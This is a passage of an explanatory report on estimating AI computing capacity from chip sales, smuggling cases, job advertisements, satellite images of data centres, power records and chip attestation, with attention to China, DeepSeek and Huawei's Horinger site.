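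Chinese production is harder to count. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, long relied on TSMC for logic dies and on imports for memory. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, before new US export controls cut off the supply. A company with a stockpile can keep making chips after imports stop, so counting current purchases would miss those chips.

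Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein and 805,000 from SemiAnalysis. It uses a figure of about 800,000 and suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Its total has the computing capacity of 530,000 Nvidia H100s, judged by peak speed with 8-bit numbers, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. If the Commerce Department was right, the total would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100s at most, far below that range. The range covers uncertainty within the model but not the disagreement between its sources.

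### From sales to owners

Most chip designers do not say how many chips they sell, so analysts work it out from revenue:

chips sold ≈ revenue from the product / average price

AMD, for example, said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Its main model at the time sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. If all the revenue had come from that model, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. But AMD sold several models in proportions it has not disclosed, which makes the estimate more uncertain. Nvidia publishes more about its totals. For Amazon, You and colleagues estimated the total from two data centre sites that serve Anthropic. The sites hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which they took to be roughly half of all those in use.

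Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) then divides the chips among owners, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own research on data centres. It attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter.

Koopmanschap and Barten report the totals behind these shares. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named company and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. That leaves 3.36 million with other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

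Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. Epoch AI says the likely owners are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of them and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

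A remainder of a million H100s is large enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days at 35% utilisation. About 36,000 H100s could do it in three months, and they make up less than 0.2% of the world's total. Estimates from revenue and prices are far less accurate than that. For example, Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips alone is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Timing adds to the error, because chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler. The chips may not start running in a data centre until months later. Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold do not appear in the ownership figures.

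### From owners to users

Outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chips five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
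|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, probably because it owned most of the chips it used. Google DeepMind's upper figure is two and a half times its lower one because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

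The explorer has no figures for Chinese developers. For China, analysts have mostly published national totals, and these differ mainly in what they include.

| Estimate | What it includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Official purchases by Chinese companies, including Huawei chips, to the end of 2025 | 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | Nvidia chips brought in illegally, to the end of 2025 | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) |
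| ChinaTalk | All chips in China, plus computing that Chinese users rent abroad | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) |

The first two add up to about 1.8 million. Rented computing probably accounts for much of the gap between that total and the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Chinese companies can generally use rented computing without breaking US rules.

Customs records offer another way to count chips, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* combthe records with data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. China's share of the number of chips was higher, about 18%, because it relied more on slower chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The 10% is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's figure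 of about 5% for Chinese ownership, because it is based on where chips are rather than who bought them, and the two figures cover different periods.

A chip with a Chinese buyer may not be in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that stockpile would equal more than half of the computing power Epoch AI counted as officially Chinese at the end of 2025.

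### What courts and officials have established about smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the cases of chip smuggling to China that prosecutors and journalists had described by the end of 2025. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have dealt with only a small part of this total. The one case that Epoch AI links to a plea deal, that of the company Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s.

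Two cases account for nearly 90% of the total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of all the hardware arrived there.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI allows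 for the possibility that none were smuggled, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had publicly acknowledged smuggling, after long denying it. Huang said Nvidia learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

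Nvidia says it has complied with export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He testified that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote him calling it "a real problem" to know who the end users are. They also report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang pointed to new Nvidia software that helps chips report their location, but warned that some customers and countries might not accept it.

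The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it was awkward for Nvidia to make. It doesn't show how many chips are smuggled, since Huang gave no figure. Huang is also not a disinterested witness on Megaspeed, because he had a personal relationship with one of its executives.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody caught

Smugglers who succeed leave few records, so any total depends on a guess about how many were caught. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that went missing outside China. In simplified form, the calculation is

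chips smuggled ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

Suppose 150,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents arrived. If investigators and reporters detected 25% of all smuggling, the true total would be 600,000. If they detected 10%, it would be 1.5 million, and if they detected 80%, it would be under 190,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

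Epoch AI also estimated the size of the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, some handling a few chips a month and others thousands at a time. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, with an even wider range. Epoch AI averaged the two methods to get the combined estimate of 660,000.

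The two methods agree fairly well, but they share some evidence. Several cases appear in both, and Supermicro's servers appear both in press reports on the black market and in the indictment. Averaging the results also gave a narrower range than either method did alone, which is reasonable only if their errors are largely unrelated.

Earlier estimates were broadly similar. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). A ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But that analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's model of the black market also follows CNAS's method, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

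Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two governments' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country, but a gap this large in this product supports the view that smuggling was substantial. The comparison covers only one route, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's larger total.

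### The reports about DeepSeek

The most specific accusations against a Chinese developer concern DeepSeek. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official as saying that DeepSeek had large volumes of restricted H100s and had tried to get round export controls through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

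In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Intermediaries had supposedly installed them in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to leave, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres but would pursue any tip. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

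None of these reports includes evidence that outsiders can check, and Nvidia's early denials are less credible after Huang's testimony. The best public support for the reports is the Blackwell fingerprint that Unemployment Labs found in recent DeepSeek models, but DeepSeek could have left it by renting Blackwells in another country, which might have been legal.

### Claims to have used Chinese chips

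Chinese developers have also said that they use Chinese chips, and they have reasons to emphasize this. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe pressure to build a fully domestic industry. They also argue that Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips can handle frontier models, while DeepSeek needs chips it cannot otherwise buy. Both companies therefore gain if people believe DeepSeek runs well on Huawei hardware.

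When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends in some of V4's training. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean the pretraining run or the lighter work that follows it.

That July, a transcript leaked online from a private session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had answered investors' questions for about four hours. In it Liang says that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak and that DeepSeek had paused a fundraising round, which suggests that the transcript is at least broadly genuine. The figures may still be inaccurate, since Liang was speaking to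 people whose money DeepSeek wanted.

Cunningham checked Liang's figures against the chips' specifications and found the ratio of four to one reasonable for serving users, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data through memory. For training, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. A fleet of 16,000 Ascends could process roughly 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the fleet could plausibly serve them and do much of the later training.

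Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would take about 49 days to pretrain a model of Kimi K3's size. At the same rate, 16,000 chips would take about five months, during which they could not serve users. The leak is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still use Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

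DeepSeek's most recent statement is only about serving users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's performance figures for the Ascend 950DT, including about 138 tokens per second for a single user, and reports its statement that the system already handles large-scale live traffic. Anyone with the same chips can now test the speed, but only DeepSeek knows how much of its traffic runs on the chips.

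Two other companies say they have trained whole models on Chinese chips. One, Z.ai, says it did so for its image generator, GLM-Image. That model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest models, so the claim is easy to believe but implies little about the larger models.

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, which implies about 10²⁵ FLOP. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's newer chips, which have at least 112, and points to something like the older Ascend 910B, which has 64. Cunningham calculated that 50,000 of those could finish the run in about 33 days at 30% utilisation, allowing for breakdowns.

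The story is consistent, and the lack of an Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat's weights fits it too. But Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or what utilisation it achieved, so outsiders can say only that the claim is feasible. If it is true, a Chinese company has already pretrained a large model without Nvidia, although LongCat performs much worse than the leading models.

### Job advertisements

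Companies reveal some of their hardware when they recruit, because they have to tell engineers what skills they need. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines advertisements from six companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

One ByteDance job advertisement sought an engineer to speed up the system that runs its models, using Nvidia's CUDA programming software and another package that works only with Nvidia chips. This is strong evidence that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia hardware. Another advertisement gave preference to people who had worked with Chinese chips from Huawei or Cambricon, which shows that ByteDance is interested in those chips but not how many it has.

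Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. This agrees with Cunningham's reading of the DeepSeek leak and with older evidence from CNAS (2025), which found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models made exclusively in China. Meituan's LongCat would be an exception.

The advertisements also show that MiniMax was recruiting people to help build its own data centres, and that DeepSeek was recruiting for one in Inner Mongolia, where the American official said its Blackwells were. The DeepSeek advertisement makes the official's account slightly more credible, but does not show which chips are inside. Wu, Denain and Ho looked for signs of computing rented abroad and found none. That means little, because a company can rent foreign chips without mentioning them in a job advertisement.

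A company has less reason to mislead in a job advertisement than in a press release, because a misleading one would attract the wrong applicants. But job advertisements are also publicity, and Z.ai's boast about GLM-Image appeared in one.

### From a chip count to a training run

A count of a whole country's chips sets a very high upper limit on the size of a training run. With 1.8 million H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation, China could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. No developer could use all of that for one model, because the chips belong to many companies, and chips from different makers use different software and connections, which makes them very hard to combine in a single run. A national count is therefore more useful for comparing countries than for ruling out a particular project.

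A complete count of one company's chips can put a low enough limit on its computing power to be informative. If DeepSeek had only its 16,000 Huawei chips, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take it well over a year. But DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, though outsiders disagree about how many, and it may rent more.

A chip count also can't show which of its chips a company used for which model. DeepSeek could have pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips in China or on rented ones abroad, and then served it on Huawei's, without changing anyone's estimate of how many chips it owned. An outsider would need traces in the model's weights or records from the training machines to tell which chips were used.

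## Finding data centres from satellite images and power use

Sales records may show that a company bought 100,000 AI chips but not where it put them. That many chips need as much electricity as a small city, and most of the equipment that carries away their heat stands outdoors. Outsiders can therefore find large data centres in satellite images and estimate their computing capacity without the owner's cooperation.

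### What a data centre looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along its side. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, although in China the substation is often inside a building, so only the cables are visible.

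Epoch AI usually gets some idea of where to look from news reports, permits or company announcements. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching a whole country for a site that nobody has mentioned would be much harder.

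### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

The calculation has three steps:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power per chip

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of the chip / peak speed of an H100

IT power is the maximum power the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting, and the power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network.

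An outside estimate of the chips at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, closely matched figures the company later published. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on the site in August 2025 and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts (MW) of cooling, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each GB200 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so this equals about 275,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a SpaceX stock-market filing described the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW. The match is encouraging, but SpaceXAI is unusually open about its hardware. At most sites, analysts also have to work out which chips are inside.

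The largest error in the first step comes from the capacity of each cooling unit, which Epoch AI estimates from features such as the number and size of its fans. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true figure could be up to twice or as little as half the estimate. In practice the method has been more accurate than that. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, it gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by a permit. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's result was 77% to 118% of it. Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of this data, so the model may be less accurate elsewhere. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

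Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once took the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

In the second step, analysts often infer the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can change the final figure by a factor of more than two. Some racks may also be empty. The third step adds little error if analysts have identified the chip correctly, because manufacturers publish peak speeds.

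Other documents can narrow the range of power estimates. For example, applications for air-quality permits often list the number and size of a site's generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites

Epoch AI began publishing its estimates in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put them at 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 15% of the world's total. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026, but by 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The catalogue now has 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

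Coverage roughly tripled in a year even though the world's stock of chips was growing quickly, so the original 15% mostly reflected how many sites Epoch AI had studied rather than how many outsiders could find. The catalogue still concentrates on the United States and on sites that will reach about 100 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Many of the missing chips are probably in smaller buildings that nobody is trying to hide.

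Some large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to estimate their computing capacity. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The estimate leaves out the north zone, because its buildings have few cooling towers and are therefore unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

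Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces that to 216 MW, because only about 76% of the racks in the area reportedly hold equipment. Three of the four buildings, with a combined 170 MW, were running by August 2026. In some images the fans on their cooling towers had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. The fourth building was complete but showed no sign of running.

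Cottier and Bye estimated that the three buildings at Horinger held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, and the total for both types is about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million, so Horinger had about 7% of its capacity.

Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's power, a much larger share. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates from the second half of 2026 to show how much computing capacity per megawatt varies between sites.

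| Site | Chip designer | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Google Omaha | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

Colossus 2 has about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger. *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite* (Mainenti, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of the same ratio for Nvidia's newest chips, so a Chinese site with as much power as an American one might have only 40% of its computing capacity. Even among American sites, New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity.

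The ratio can also change at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by late 2028 the site's power will grow by two-thirds and its computing capacity will reach four and a half times its present level. If an owner replaced old chips with more efficient ones that drew the same total power, the equipment outside would not need to change, so satellite images would probably not show the upgrade.

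Horinger is clearly far smaller than Colossus 2. Its 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13% of the central estimate for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The gap with Colossus 2 is unlikely to close soon, because Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028 and Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million a year earlier.

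The Horinger estimate depends partly on the chip counts, because Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's sales to decide which chips were inside. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which they found plausible. But in June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official forecast that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If that forecast was right, Horinger would hold the equivalent of more than half of the year's production. That seems high for one site, so the racks might be emptier than Cottier and Bye assumed.

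### Announcements that images can test

3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity at the site when Musk announced it had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's timeline has the site passing 900 MW only in June 2026. Another American company, Fermi America, says on its website that its huge Project Matador is under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable construction there for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

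Satellite images could also test a report about Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg story, based on one unnamed source, that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre and switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of Chinese chips would come to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, six times Horinger's total. That is hard to reconcile with Cottier and Bye's search unless they missed the site, Z.ai finished it later, or most of it is still empty. Images could show whether a site has enough cooling for a gigawatt, but not whether every chip inside is Chinese.

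### How small a site can be before it disappears

Large sites are relatively easy to find because they need unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this changes as a site shrinks, assuming that 1 MW supports about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
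| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings of many kinds |

A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so a row of cooling towers beside it would stand out. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site looks like an ordinary commercial building, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites above about 10 MW, and that smaller ones are much harder to find.

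Their main experimental evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show that it always misses small ones. A program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test results don't establish where in that range detection starts to fail.

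Recognising known data centres is easier than searching a country for unknown ones. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, searching a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms, which someone would have to check.

The limit applies to heat, so the amount of computing that can go undetected depends on how efficient the chips are. At the ratios in the earlier table, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger and 11,800 at Colossus 2. More efficient chips will raise both figures.

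All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence services, however, may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the effects of concealment and of intelligence capabilities are both very uncertain.

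### Electricity records and witnesses

A data centre draws large, steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but it may come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A steady load of 1 MW could also come from a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

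Electricity records are most useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an odd pattern of power use. A foreign government would usually need the electricity company's cooperation to get these records, and they may leave out power that a site generates itself. A local utility document from May 2025, cited by Cleanview, shows that the older Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid, with another 150 MW requested. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, so records of grid supply alone would understate what it uses.

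Employees and former employees can say what a building is for, which neither images nor electricity records can establish. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production and how a developer builds its models. But a small site has fewer employees who could come forward.

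Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a single training run across several sites, so a search would have to find small sites as well as large ones.

### Capacity and use

The estimates from images show what a site could do with all its equipment running at full power. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Thermal images can add some detail. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a satellite image that shows heat from the cooling systems and transformers at a cryptocurrency mine. SatVu, which took the image, says such images show which parts of a site are operating.

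Dated images can set an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. From June 2025 to May 2026, Horinger had only one AI building in operation, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, it could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. If its capacity was twice the estimate, the limit would be about 10²⁶ FLOP.

Images cannot show who used that capacity or whether they were training a model or running one for customers. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but it shares them with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Horinger's servers can be used for both training and inference, and the fans on the roof run during both.

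## Reports signed by the chips themselves

Satellite images can show how much computing a building could hold, but not which chips are inside or what they are doing. The chips could provide some of that information through attestation, in which a chip reports on itself or its software and signs the report with a key held inside the chip. Nvidia's recent AI chips already have this feature, which Nvidia built so that companies could run private work on rented servers without trusting their owner. The feature would have to meet a higher standard under an international agreement, because the owner might be a government that wanted to cheat.

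### How attestation works

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways of using hardware to check or enforce AI rules, and describes the attestation system in Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory. Only that key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nvidia issues a certificate to confirm that the public key belongs to a real Nvidia chip.

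When the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It also calculates a short fingerprint, called a measurement, from the software's code. Changing a single character of the code would completely change the fingerprint.

To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it. The number is new each time, so the owner can't pass off an old report as current. The verifier then checks that the signature matches the public key, that Nvidia's certificate covers that key, and that the measurement matches software the verifier has approved.

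A valid signature and certificate show that the chip is genuine. The time the reply takes gives a rough idea of where the chip is, and the fingerprint in the report identifies the program that ran on it. But the fingerprint is useful only if the verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, has read the program and calculated its fingerprint independently.

This system cannot detect a chip that sends no report. A company with 50,000 registered chips and 20,000 smuggled ones could return 50,000 accurate reports. Signed reports can help show that a company's declaration is correct, but the verifier needs production and sales records to judge whether the declaration is complete.

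### Timing a reply to locate a chip

American interest in locating chips comes mainly from the smuggling cases. GPS would be more precise than timing, but easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, therefore recommends timing the chip's replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so

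maximum distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers 1,500 km in that time, so the chip can't be farther away than that. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the whole route was fibre. A cautious verifier would use 1,500 km, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

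The chip will usually be much closer than the limit, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its reply. The verifier could subtract the signing time to get a tighter limit, but only if it was sure nobody could make the chip sign faster.

A limit of 1,500 km is tight enough in some places but not in others. Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply would rule Hainan out. But Hanoi is only about 330 km from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule Nanning out.

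Timing can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, because a slow reply may come from a nearby chip on a congested network. The method also locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so it works only as long as the key stays inside the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, while *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The report found that the best option was to combine timing with physical inspections. According to the report, the system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but would have serious shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

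Chips can be resold several times, so CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for keeping track of where each one should be. It also recommends that an independent body run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Another problem is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, though that looks weaker now that Nvidia is using location software on a large number of chips. The problem of identifying users remains, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, and every one of those chips could truthfully report that it was outside China.

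### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

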